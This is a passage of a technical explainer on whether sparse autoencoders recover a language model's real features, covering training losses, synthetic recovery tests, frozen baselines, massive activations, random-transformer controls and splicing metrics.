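# Does Sparse Reconstruction Find a Language Model's Real Features?

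## How a sparse autoencoder is trained, and what a "real feature" could be

A large language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The model has a stack of layers, and at each layer it computes a vector of numbers for every token, called the token's activation at that layer. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, this vector has 2,304 entries. These vectors hold all the information the model carries from one layer to the next, such as the fact that a sentence is in French. The model learns how to encode this information during training, without developers choosing the encoding or labeling the entries.

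A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate, simpler neural network trained to rebuild each of a language model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. SAEs have been a mainstay of mechanistic interpretability, the study of neural networks' internal computations, since 2023. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and the use of few directions. Researchers who use SAEs hope that, as a by-product, the dictionary's directions will match the features the language model itself uses, but the training procedure does not check whether they do.

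### Activations, neurons and superposition

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a running vector for each token, the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. One part of a layer, the attention module, brings in information from other tokens; the other part, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on each token separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update as

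$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$ and $h'_\ell$ is the stream once attention has made its addition. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step.) At any layer, then, the vector equals the token's starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added. Activations are sums by construction. The difficulty is to know which summands are worth naming.

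The obvious candidates for real features are neurons, the single entries of an MLP's hidden layer. Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The case for single entries is even weaker in the residual stream, where no coordinate axis is special. If we multiply every vector there by an invertible matrix, and multiply the weights that read the vectors by its inverse, the model computes the same outputs with different entries.

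Features may instead be directions other than the axes. The linear representation hypothesis holds that an activation is a sum of feature directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) cites a well-known result on word vectors, in which the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen", as if gender and royalty each had a direction. Only the step from features to activation has to be linear, so the features can be complicated functions of the text. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one. A good deal of evidence supports the weak version, that models represent some concepts this way. Experiments have shown that the strong version, that models represent all concepts this way, is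 false for some models.

A space of $n$ dimensions can hold at most $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but a language model presumably represents far more than 2,304 things. According to the superposition hypothesis, the model stores more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. This is possible because the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions that fit into a space grows exponentially with its dimension. The overlap causes interference, meaning that a feature that is present makes its neighbours look slightly present too. Interference matters little if features are rare, because two neighbours then seldom occur together.

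Elhage and colleagues observed this in a very small network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When all the features were present most of the time, the network stored only the two most important ones, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, in two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. The researchers thought it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, and Barez and colleagues note that polysemantic neurons can arise without it.

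### The network and its loss

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a code $z$, a list of $m$ numbers that are mostly zero, and the decoder turns the code back into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the activation:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i\, d_i$$

Each of the $m$ units is called a latent. Row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ determines which activations switch latent $i$ on, the function $\sigma$ sets most latents to zero, and the vector $d_i$ is the direction that latent $i$ contributes when it is on. Together, these directions form the dictionary. We use "latent" for what the SAE has learned because, as Sharkey and colleagues explain, "feature" already has several different meanings.

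A sparse autoencoder usually has many more latents than the activation has entries. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on MLP activations with 512 entries.

Training minimises a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(z)$$

The first term of the loss is the squared error of the reconstruction, summed over all entries of the vector. The second is a penalty on codes that are not sparse, and $\lambda$ sets how much extra error is acceptable in exchange for a sparser code. The language model stays frozen throughout and only supplies activations, of which Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion. Its predictions do not enter the loss. Bricken and colleagues saw this as an advantage, because a latent's effect on the predictions can then serve as an independent check.

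Four ways of imposing sparsity are in common use.

- L1: the penalty is the sum of the latents' strengths, $\sum_i |z_i|$, which pushes weak latents all the way down to zero.
- TopK: the encoder keeps the $k$ strongest latents for each token and sets the rest to zero, so the loss needs no penalty.
- BatchTopK: the encoder spends the same average budget across a whole batch of activations, and, as *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) puts it, complex samples can then have more active latents than simple ones.
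- JumpReLU: every latent has its own learned threshold below which it outputs zero, and the penalty is a flat charge for each active latent.

An L1 penalty can be reduced without making the code any sparser. Halving every number in the code and doubling the length of every direction halves the penalty but leaves the reconstruction unchanged, so researchers usually fix the directions at length one. JumpReLU's penalty is a fixed amount for each active latent. A tiny change to a threshold normally doesn't change the number of active latents, so this penalty gives training no slope to follow. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) handles this by estimating the slope of the *average* loss from activations close to the threshold.

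To describe a trained SAE, researchers report one number for sparsity and one for accuracy. L0 is the average number of latents active per token. Explained variance is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction captures:

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\mathbb{E}[x]\rVert_2^2}$$

The fraction on the right is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). An SAE that always output the average activation would have an FVU of 1, and one that reconstructed every activation perfectly would have an FVU of 0. Some papers, including *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024, from OpenAI), call the FVU normalised mean squared error. The SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) had 73,728 latents and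 an L0 of between 80 and 320, so well under one per cent of the dictionary was active on a typical token. For a given method and dictionary size, a lower L0 typically means a higher FVU, so neither number is very informative without the other.

### Why the sparsest accurate code should reveal the directions

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) made the original argument for this loss in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They assume that every activation is a sum of unknown vectors, with only a few present at a time. The aim is to find a dictionary in which each unknown vector has a close match. Reconstruction alone cannot produce such a dictionary, because with more directions than dimensions, the same activation can be put together in infinitely many ways.

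A small example shows the problem and the proposed cure. Take three directions of length one in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

$$f_1 = (1,\,0), \quad f_2 = \left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \quad f_3 = \left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

They sum to zero. Adding all three to any vector therefore changes nothing, and

$$f_1 = f_1 + (f_1 + f_2 + f_3) = 2f_1 + f_2 + f_3$$

The codes (1, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 1) both reconstruct the activation $f_1$ perfectly, so the squared error is zero for each and can't distinguish between them. The sparsity term can, because the first code has one active latent and an L1 penalty of 1, while the second has three active latents and a penalty of 4. If the model really did write $f_1$ and nothing else, the sparser code is the correct one.

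This argument holds only if the model's features are rare enough for the sparsest code to be the true one. Suppose the model had in fact written all three directions, with strengths 2, 1 and 1. The activation would be the same point in the plane, so the sparsest code would again be (1, 0, 0), but all three strengths would be wrong. We can't tell the two cases apart from the activation alone. Elhage and colleagues likewise point out that, in superposition generally, several different reconstructions fit a single activation when too many features are present at once.

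So far the directions were given, but an SAE also has to find them. This is much harder, though having a lot of data helps. Suppose there are thousands of activations, each a positive multiple of $f_1$, $f_2$ or $f_3$ alone, so that they form three rays from the origin in the plane. A dictionary whose three directions lie along the rays can reconstruct every point with one latent. If one of the directions is off its ray, every point on that ray either needs two latents or is reconstructed slightly wrong. Over the whole dataset, the true directions therefore give the best combination of sparsity and accuracy. Cunningham and colleagues cite experimental and theoretical evidence that reconstruction with an L1 penalty can recover the vectors that generated the data. These results hold only under certain conditions, and whether language models meet them is a separate question. Korznikov and colleagues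 accordingly describe the step from good reconstruction and sparsity to the true features as a premise of the method.

Bricken and colleagues added two more practical arguments. One is against training language models without superposition, which looks like a cleaner alternative. They tried it, and the neurons stayed polysemantic. A calculation shows why. Suppose four features A, B, C and D are equally common and mutually exclusive, each determines the next token, and the model has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires for A alone, the model gets A right and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of $\tfrac34 \ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires for A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The polysemantic neuron gives the lower loss even without superposition. They concluded that it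 is better to leave the model as it is and decompose its activations after training.

The other argument concerns the encoder, which is a single matrix multiplication followed by a threshold. Classical algorithms are more powerful because they search for the best code for each activation separately. Bricken and colleagues worried that they might be too powerful and recover features that the model itself can't extract. Finding the exact sparsest code is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case quickly, and a language model certainly doesn't do it between one layer and the next. An SAE's encoder is built much like one of the model's own MLP layers, so it should be able to extract roughly what the model can from an activation. This is a good plausibility argument, but it introduces a new consideration, which is what the model can use rather than what its activations consist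 of.

### From images to frontier models

The mathematics behind sparse autoencoders is older than language models. In the 1990s the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field learned dictionaries that rebuild photographs of natural scenes from a few elements at a time, and the elements resembled the responses of cells in the primary visual cortex. Machine-learning researchers later adopted the idea for neural networks. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) traces both the L1 loss and the TopK rule to work from the early 2010s, in which latents trained directly on images came to detect edges and the like. In 2021 Yun and colleagues applied dictionary learning to the residual stream of a language model, and after the 2022 work on superposition, several groups turned to SAEs to undo superposition.

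Two papers in autumn 2023 established the approach. Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. They had GPT-4 describe what each latent responds to, then scored how well the description predicted the latent's activity on other text. The latents scored well above neurons, random directions and older statistical methods, although the advantage shrank in later layers and had almost disappeared by the last. A few weeks later, Bricken and colleagues decomposed the MLP activations of a one-layer transformer and examined 4,096 latents in detail, including some for DNA sequences and legal language.

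Researchers soon trained larger SAEs. In 2024 Anthropic trained a dictionary of 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, though Gao and colleagues report that only 12 million of them were ever active. Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4. Google DeepMind published collections of SAEs for its open Gemma 2 models, and later for Gemma 3, so people without the means to train their own SAEs could use the method.

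### Three meanings of "real feature"

None of this settles what an SAE would have to find to succeed. Bricken and colleagues left open whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are only a convenient description after the fact. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature and were not fully satisfied with any. Two years later, Sharkey and colleagues still found no satisfying formal definition. In practice, researchers use "feature" in at least three senses.

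In the first sense, a real feature is one of the directions from which activations are built. Cunningham and colleagues assume this when they write activations as sums of unknown vectors. The three-direction example has a right answer in this sense.

In a second, causal sense, a real feature is a variable that the model's later computation uses. Information present in an activation counts only if some later layer uses it and that use affects the output.

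Third, a real feature may be a concept that a person would recognise, such as Korean text or the end of a quotation. Similarly, Peng and colleagues call a feature interpretable if its values track the presence of a single concept that people can put into words.

Researchers often combine these senses. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a structure in activation space that both predicts a concept and has a causal bearing on it. This is a reasonable description of the ideal case, and some latents seem to fit it. Cunningham and colleagues found one that fires on apostrophes. When they removed its contribution from the residual stream, the prediction that fell most was the letter "s", as expected if the model uses the latent to complete "let's" or a possessive. The same dictionary had other apostrophe latents, one for contractions like "I'll" and another for "don't" and "won't". A person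 would probably have named one concept where the dictionary has at least three latents, and it is not obvious that the person would be right.

A feature can also be real in one sense but not in another. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, treats recovering a known structure, giving features a meaning, identifying the model's actual computation and being useful for a task as four separate outcomes, and stresses that success on one does not imply success on another. Recognisability is the easiest sense to separate from the others. Elhage and colleagues observe that a model which predicts protein folding may well rely on a chemical structure that no chemist has described. That structure would be real in the first two senses but not in the third.

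Causal use is hard to establish because an edit that changes the output does not prove that the model normally works that way. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a counterexample from Makelov and colleagues (2024), which can be shown in a simplified form. Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is 1 or −1 depending on some concept, but nothing later in the model reads it. The second affects the output but is always 0 in normal operation. Moving the activation (1, 0) along the diagonal direction (1, 1) until it matches (−1, 0) in that direction gives (0, −1). The second entry is now nonzero, so the output changes and the diagonal looks like the model's variable for the concept, even though the edit works through a route that the model never normally uses. The opposite error is also possible. If a model computes something along two parallel routes, removing a feature it uses may leave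 the output unchanged.

An SAE's loss bears directly only on the first sense, so an SAE can achieve a low loss while doing badly on the second. Suppose that activations are built from two perpendicular directions. The first has strength 10 when a token is inside quotation marks and 0 otherwise. The second has strength 0 or 1, and it is the only one that later layers read. Each is present half the time, independently of the other. An SAE with a single latent, pointing along the first direction, explains 99 per cent of the variance. Its latent matches a direction from which the activations are built, and any reader would recognise what it marks, but the SAE has missed the only variable the model uses.

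## What the squared-error term rewards

The squared-error term rewards reconstructing a feature only to the extent that the feature changes the activations, which depends on how often it is present and how strong it is. When features do not overlap, we can calculate the reward for each one exactly.

### The cost of leaving a feature out

Suppose every activation is a sum of perpendicular directions of length one,

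$$x = \sum_i a_i f_i$$

where $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, and is zero when the feature is absent. Now take a dictionary that contains every direction except $f_j$. No other direction can rebuild the missing piece, so the reconstruction is off by $a_j f_j$ and the squared error is $a_j^2$. The average over all tokens is

$$\mathbb{E}[a_j^2] = p_j \cdot \mathbb{E}[a_j^2 \mid f_j \text{ present}]$$

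or the probability that the feature is present times its mean squared strength when it is.

Leaving out a feature that is present on one token in ten at strength 1 adds 0.1 to the average squared error. Leaving out one that is present on one token in a million at strength 5 adds 0.000025, which is 4,000 times less. (The decoder's constant term can stand in for a feature's average, which lowers the first figure to 0.09 and barely changes the second.) An SAE with fewer latents than there are features gets the lowest error by keeping the features with the largest product of frequency and squared strength, regardless of how the model uses them. If feature directions overlap, leaving one out can add less error than this but not more, because the others can reconstruct part of it.

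Omitting a rare feature still adds some error, so a large enough dictionary would do best by including it. Part of the difficulty with rare features therefore comes from training rather than the objective. Each training step moves a latent's direction in proportion to the latent's strength times the remaining error, and tokens on which the latent is off contribute nothing. In a run of 500 million tokens, a one-in-a-million feature appears about 500 times. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) shows that such infrequent updates slow the learning of rare features, and proposes rescaling the updates so that rare and common features learn at the same local rate. On synthetic data, the paper's method, which also replaces the encoder with an iterative search, detected rare features with few misses or false alarms. It needed fewer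 training samples than a version with ordinary updates.

### A test with known features

Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on synthetic data whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation by adding up about 20 of them, with strengths mostly near 1. They then trained SAEs with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, matching the data. Earlier synthetic tests had typically used about twice as many features as dimensions, which makes the problem much easier. The researchers measured recovery by the cosine similarity between each true feature and the closest latent direction (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones).

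They tried four kinds of SAE: TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka. A Matryoshka SAE trains nested dictionaries, so its first latents have to give a usable reconstruction on their own.

In the first regime, all features were equally common. TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them. The other three SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67 per cent of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a match above 0.8. In the second regime, the feature frequencies had a long tail, as they seem to in real models, and ranged from about one token in 16 to one in 300,000. All four SAEs explained 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

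This result is unsurprising given the feature frequencies in the second regime. At those frequencies, the most common 8 per cent of features carry more than half of the total variance, while the rarer half together carry less than 1 per cent. An SAE could therefore miss 1,600 rare features with almost no increase in squared error.

Weighting by variance can't explain the failures in the first regime, because leaving out any feature there adds about the same error. All four architectures minimise the same squared error, and TopK's success shows that the data were sufficient to find the directions. The difference must come from how each architecture imposes sparsity and how training proceeds. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK leaves less room for alternative solutions because it strictly limits how many directions each individual activation can use. Alternatives exist because, with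 3,200 directions to choose from in only 100 dimensions, an encoder can find 20 that roughly fit almost any activation, whether or not they are the true ones. The clearest evidence for variance weighting is TopK's fall from 99.9 to 43 per cent, since only the frequencies had changed.

The link between reconstruction and recovery may be loose even when an SAE explains much more than 71 per cent of the variance. On SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark with correlated features, a TopK SAE with an L0 of 20 explained 89.7 per cent of the variance, and a BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 100 explained 89.1 per cent. The average similarity between true features and their closest latents was 0.64 for the first and 0.49 for the second. Two SAEs with nearly the same explained variance can thus differ a good deal in how closely their latents match the true features, although their unequal L0 makes this a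 loose comparison.

### Frozen dictionaries on real activations

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues turned the question around and asked how well an SAE can score if it is not free to learn them. They had noticed that a JumpReLU SAE reached an explained variance of 0.80 after 5 per cent of its training, against a final 0.86, while most of its directions were still close to their random starting points. This led them to build three handicapped versions:

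- The frozen decoder keeps its random directions throughout, and only the encoder learns.
- The soft-frozen decoder can adjust each direction, but the cosine similarity with its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or more.
- The frozen encoder keeps random encoder weights, so that only the thresholds and the decoder learn.

The scores below are for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and averaged over three runs.

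| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The versions differ most clearly in explained variance. The fully trained SAEs scored significantly higher in all 30 comparisons across layers and models, though SAEs with a soft-frozen decoder still reached most of that level.

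To measure interpretability, the researchers scored machine-written descriptions of 200 latents, much as Cunningham and colleagues had done. Here, GPT-4o-mini used each description to guess which of 100 text passages activate the latent. Half of them do, so random guessing would score about 0.5. The fully trained SAE scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88. With a frozen encoder, about 30 per cent of latents still scored above 0.7.

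Sparse probing measures how well one latent, or a few, can predict a label such as the language or sentiment of a text. Guessing would again score 0.5. With a single latent, the model with a frozen decoder scores within 0.03 of the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues point out that the probe uses the best latent out of tens of thousands, some of which will track a given concept by chance.

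Causal editing swaps latents between two inputs and checks the model's answers. If the latents for "Tokyo" replace those for "Paris", we might expect the model to place Paris in Japan while still answering that people there speak French. The score averages the success of the intended change and the preservation of everything else, so an edit that does nothing should get about 0.5. On layer 12, the soft-frozen and fully trained versions both score a respectable 0.73. But on layer 19 and on Llama-3-8B, even fully trained SAEs score only 0.51 to 0.53. One frozen run on Llama-3-8B explained none of the variance and still scored 0.485, so a tie in these two settings is weak evidence about either SAE.

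The paper's abstract describes the baselines as matching fully trained SAEs, which is a bit generous to the baselines. The paper compares full training with the best baseline on each metric, but no single baseline does well on all of them. Full training was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-latent probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing.

The baselines are also not fully random. Interpretability and probing scores depend on when a latent fires. The encoder controls this, and the frozen-decoder baseline has a fully trained encoder. The version that randomises the encoder does worse on both scores. In the soft-frozen baseline, the decoder directions can still turn towards features. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, and Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has practically no chance of having a similarity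 of 0.8 or more with any starting direction. But a latent that turns as far as the 0.8 limit allows towards a perpendicular feature reaches a similarity of 0.6 with it, thirty times the typical chance value, which may be enough to be useful. Tightening the limit to 0.95 caps this similarity at about 0.31, and the scores hold up fairly well, which supports the researchers' case: editing falls from 0.73 to 0.68 and single-latent probing from 0.66 to 0.64.

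So the experiment shows that an SAE can reach scores the field has treated as good without its directions closely matching anything in the model, but not that fully trained SAEs have failed to find real features. Korznikov and colleagues explicitly present their result as a criticism of the evaluations rather than a verdict on SAEs. They recommend training the frozen versions alongside any new SAE and reporting the gap on each metric.

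Some later work has adopted baselines of this kind. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), which studies image models, found that an untrained SAE matches labelled concepts better as its dictionary grows, and therefore subtracts the untrained score from the trained one. On some tasks, trained SAEs do much better than untrained ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) used SAE codes to match corresponding terms across biomedical vocabularies, knowledge graphs and languages, giving rare latents more weight. A random encoder with the same number of latents and nearly the same average sparsity did worse than the raw activations on every task, and the trained SAE clearly outperformed it. Part of the gap between the two may arise because the random codes were spread less evenly, with 11 per cent of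 their latents never firing on a calibration sample. The result is still good evidence that training an SAE adds something on a task that emphasises the rare latents to which squared error gives the least weight.

### One direction that dominates the score

A feature's weight in the squared error also depends on its strength, and in many language models one direction is strong enough to outweigh everything else. These models produce massive activations, extremely large values in a few entries of the vector at a few tokens, often the first in the text. They serve as attention sinks, drawing attention to those tokens largely regardless of content. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) studied how this affects SAEs in ten models and found that 70 to 99.9 per cent of the variance in the middle layers lay along a single direction, the first principal component.

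Let $w_1$ be the share of variance along this direction. The error along it and the error in all other directions are perpendicular, so their squares add up, and the total FVU is a weighted average of two separate ones:

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_{\text{first}} + (1-w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$$

SAEs rebuild the dominant direction almost perfectly, because errors there are so expensive. The first term is then close to zero, and

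$$\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}} \approx \frac{1}{1-w_1}\,\text{FVU}_{\text{total}}$$

In Qwen-2.5-7B, $w_1$ is 0.99888 and the factor is about 890. An SAE on this model had an FVU of 0.00037, so it explained 99.96 per cent of the variance overall, but it left 33 per cent unexplained in the other 3,583 dimensions. In GPT-2, the factor is 32, and an SAE with a reported 99.6 per cent of the variance explained leaves 14 per cent unexplained in the other dimensions. In Gemma-2-2B, the factor is only 4.5, but explaining 95 per cent of the variance overall still leaves 21 per cent unexplained in the other dimensions. The approximation held to within 0.2 per cent in the models that Delisle and Tan measured.

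The dominant direction has a good claim to be a real feature in the causal sense, since the model uses it for attention sinks. One might at least expect the SAE to represent it cleanly, with one latent, but usually it doesn't. Call the dominant direction $v$, and take any direction $u$ perpendicular to it. The two latents

$$d_+ = \tfrac12 v + \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}u, \qquad d_- = \tfrac12 v - \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}u$$

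both have length one and add up to exactly $v$, because their sideways parts cancel. An SAE can rebuild the activation $100v$ with one latent along $v$ at strength 100, or with $d_+$ and $d_-$ at strength 100 each. The squared error is zero either way, and a TopK SAE that may use 64 latents has no reason to prefer the single one. A second training run might use some other perpendicular direction $u'$. Its latents would then have a cosine similarity of only 0.25 with those of the first run, although both runs rebuild $v$ perfectly.

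Real dictionaries divide the direction among 38 to 106 latents, about 1 per cent of those in use, and these latents almost never have counterparts in other runs. (Many other latents lack counterparts too, but a smaller share of them.) The latents that share the direction also look very important when removed one at a time. Removing $d_+$ from the example leaves $50v - 87u$, which contains a large sideways piece that was not in the original activation. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much worse the model's predictions get when one latent is removed. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 had no counterpart in another run, compared with about 27 in a random 50. Removing only the sideways parts accounted for 88 to 100 per cent of the damage in the four models they highlight. Anyone who uses such a ranking to find the latents that matter to the model will mostly find artifacts of how one run happened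 to build $v$.

An L1 penalty breaks the tie in favour of the single latent, because the penalty is 100 for the single latent and 200 for the pair. When Delisle and Tan added a small penalty of this kind to TopK SAEs on GPT-2, the proportion of top-50 latents that recurred in another run rose from 6.4 to 94.9 per cent, while reconstruction error changed by less than 1 per cent.

Delisle and Tan propose subtracting each activation's component along the dominant direction $v$ before training the SAE, then adding it back to the reconstruction so the language model still receives it. In the affected models, this raised recurrence among the top 50 latents from between 4 and 39.5 per cent to between 73 and 99.5 per cent. It also improved reconstruction of the remaining directions, by a third in Qwen-2.5-7B and by less than 5 per cent elsewhere, and replacing activations with their reconstructions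 harmed the model's predictions less. This is probably because a standard SAE uses about 63 of its 64 active latents on the dominant direction whenever a massive activation occurs. If an SAE is already trained, excluding latents that partly point along $v$ makes the ranking about as reproducible as retraining does. The filtered ranking is also more useful for changing a model's behaviour. When Delisle and Tan edited five of the top 50 latents to switch the model's choice between "is" and "are", the success rate in Pythia-1.4B was zero with the original ranking and 32 per cent with the filtered one.

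With the remedy, sparse-probing accuracy hardly changed, interpretability scores fell in two of the eight models tested, and the SAEs still left 11 to 28 per cent of the remaining variance unexplained. Many published SAEs avoid most of the problem. In OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 and in Google DeepMind's first Gemma Scope collection, the FVU outside the dominant direction is only 2 to 5 per cent higher than the total FVU. OpenAI's SAEs rescale every activation before encoding it, and without that step the FVU outside the dominant direction is 10.9 times the total for the same GPT-2 dictionary. A reported explained variance is therefore hard to interpret unless we know how the researchers prepared the activations.

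*Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) reports a related effect from comparing a standard SAE with one whose encoder responds to an activation's direction but not its length. The two had matching overall reconstruction scores, but 55,789 of the standard SAE's latents had no counterpart in the other SAE and mainly tracked the activation's length. The standard SAE also did much worse in sparse probing.

### Sparse autoencoders on untrained transformers

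Squared error rewards rebuilding whatever varies in the activations, including variation that comes from the text rather than from anything the model has learned. A transformer with random weights is a good test of this because it has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with versions whose weights they had redrawn at random, and with the same models before their first training step. As a control, they kept the trained weights but fed the model a new random vector for every token, even when the same word recurred.

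A language model wrote an explanation of each sampled latent, then used it to judge whether the marked tokens in a text were the ones that activate the latent. In the larger models, trained and random transformers had similar scores, while the control scored near chance. Explained variance followed much the same pattern. The control has trained weights but no stable token identities, so the interpretability score evidently depends a great deal on token identity. Training evidently matters little, since the random transformers, which have stable token identities, scored about as well without it.

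Heap and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The first is that text is already sparse, since any one word or topic is rare, and random layers preserve this sparsity. If the input is a sum of sparse features, $x = Dz$, multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives $(WD)z$, which has the same sparse code with different directions. The second is that random layers make their inputs sparser. In small simulations, a random two-layer network made even unstructured Gaussian inputs easier to rebuild from a few latents. The researchers found some support for both explanations and did not decide between them.

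The paper drew quick replies, several of which are collected in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*. The main objection there is that SAEs on random transformers mostly find latents for single tokens. A latent that fires only on the word "file" is easy to explain, so it scores well without revealing anything about the model. The thread also quotes the control that Bricken and colleagues ran in 2023 on a one-layer transformer with random weights. They also found many single-token latents and could not make sense of most of the others. Leo Gao, first author on OpenAI's study, blamed the evaluation methods and was willing to bet that latents from random networks are much worse than those from real ones.

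The paper's own data largely support this objection. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity spreads over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things, while in random models the latents stayed tied to one or a few tokens. The paper claims only that average interpretability scores can't show that SAEs have found what trained models have learned, not that SAEs miss it.

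One commenter in the thread was unsurprised for another reason. They expected SAEs to learn features of the data, not of the model. The objection about single tokens doesn't answer this worry, because a better score would not change what the SAE's training rewards. The worry may apply less to other kinds of data. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work by Karvonen and colleagues in which SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing transformers than from random ones. They suggest that a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare in the way that words are, so the data contains less sparse structure for a random network to preserve.

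## What happens when the reconstruction is put back into the model

Squared error measures how far a reconstruction lies from the original activation, but not how much the difference affects the language model's predictions. To measure that, researchers replace the activation with its reconstruction and run the remaining layers. If the prediction gets worse, the SAE has lost something that the model uses. This test would reveal the SAE's failure in the quotation-marks example, where it explained 99 per cent of the variance but missed the only variable that later layers used.

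### The splicing test

The test has four steps:

1. Run the unmodified model on text that the SAE was not trained on, and record the probability of every possible next token.
2. Run the model on the same text again, but stop at the chosen layer and pass each token's activation through the SAE.
3. Replace the activations with their reconstructions and let the later layers continue from there.
4. Compare the two sets of predictions.

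There are two common ways to compare them. Cross-entropy, the loss that language models minimise in training, depends only on the probability $q_t$ that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

$$\text{CE} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln q_t$$

Cross-entropy (CE) here uses the natural logarithm, so its unit is the nat. A loss of 3.0 nats means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of $e^{-3}$, or about 1 in 20. The corresponding perplexity, $e^{\text{CE}}$, is about 20. The splice cost is the rise in cross-entropy when the reconstruction replaces the activation.

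The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the spliced model with the original model instead of with the text. If $p(v)$ is the original probability of token $v$ and $q(v)$ the spliced one, it is

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\,\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

also in nats. It is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical. Suppose the original model gives the correct token a probability of 0.2 and two wrong tokens 0.7 and 0.1, and the spliced model swaps the two wrong ones. The correct token still has 0.2, so the cross-entropy does not change, but the KL divergence is 1.17 nats. If the next tokens really were random draws from the original model's own probabilities, the average splice cost would equal the average KL divergence. On real text the two can differ, and only the KL divergence registers every change in the predictions.

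### Loss recovered, and a baseline that flatters it

Many papers turn the splice cost into a percentage by comparing it with the damage done by replacing the activation with a vector of zeros:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{\text{CE}_{\text{zero}} - \text{CE}_{\text{spliced}}}{\text{CE}_{\text{zero}} - \text{CE}_{\text{original}}}$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 100 per cent, and one that is no better than replacing the activations with zeros scores 0. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which proposes dictionaries with far fewer learned parameters, still reports its results this way.

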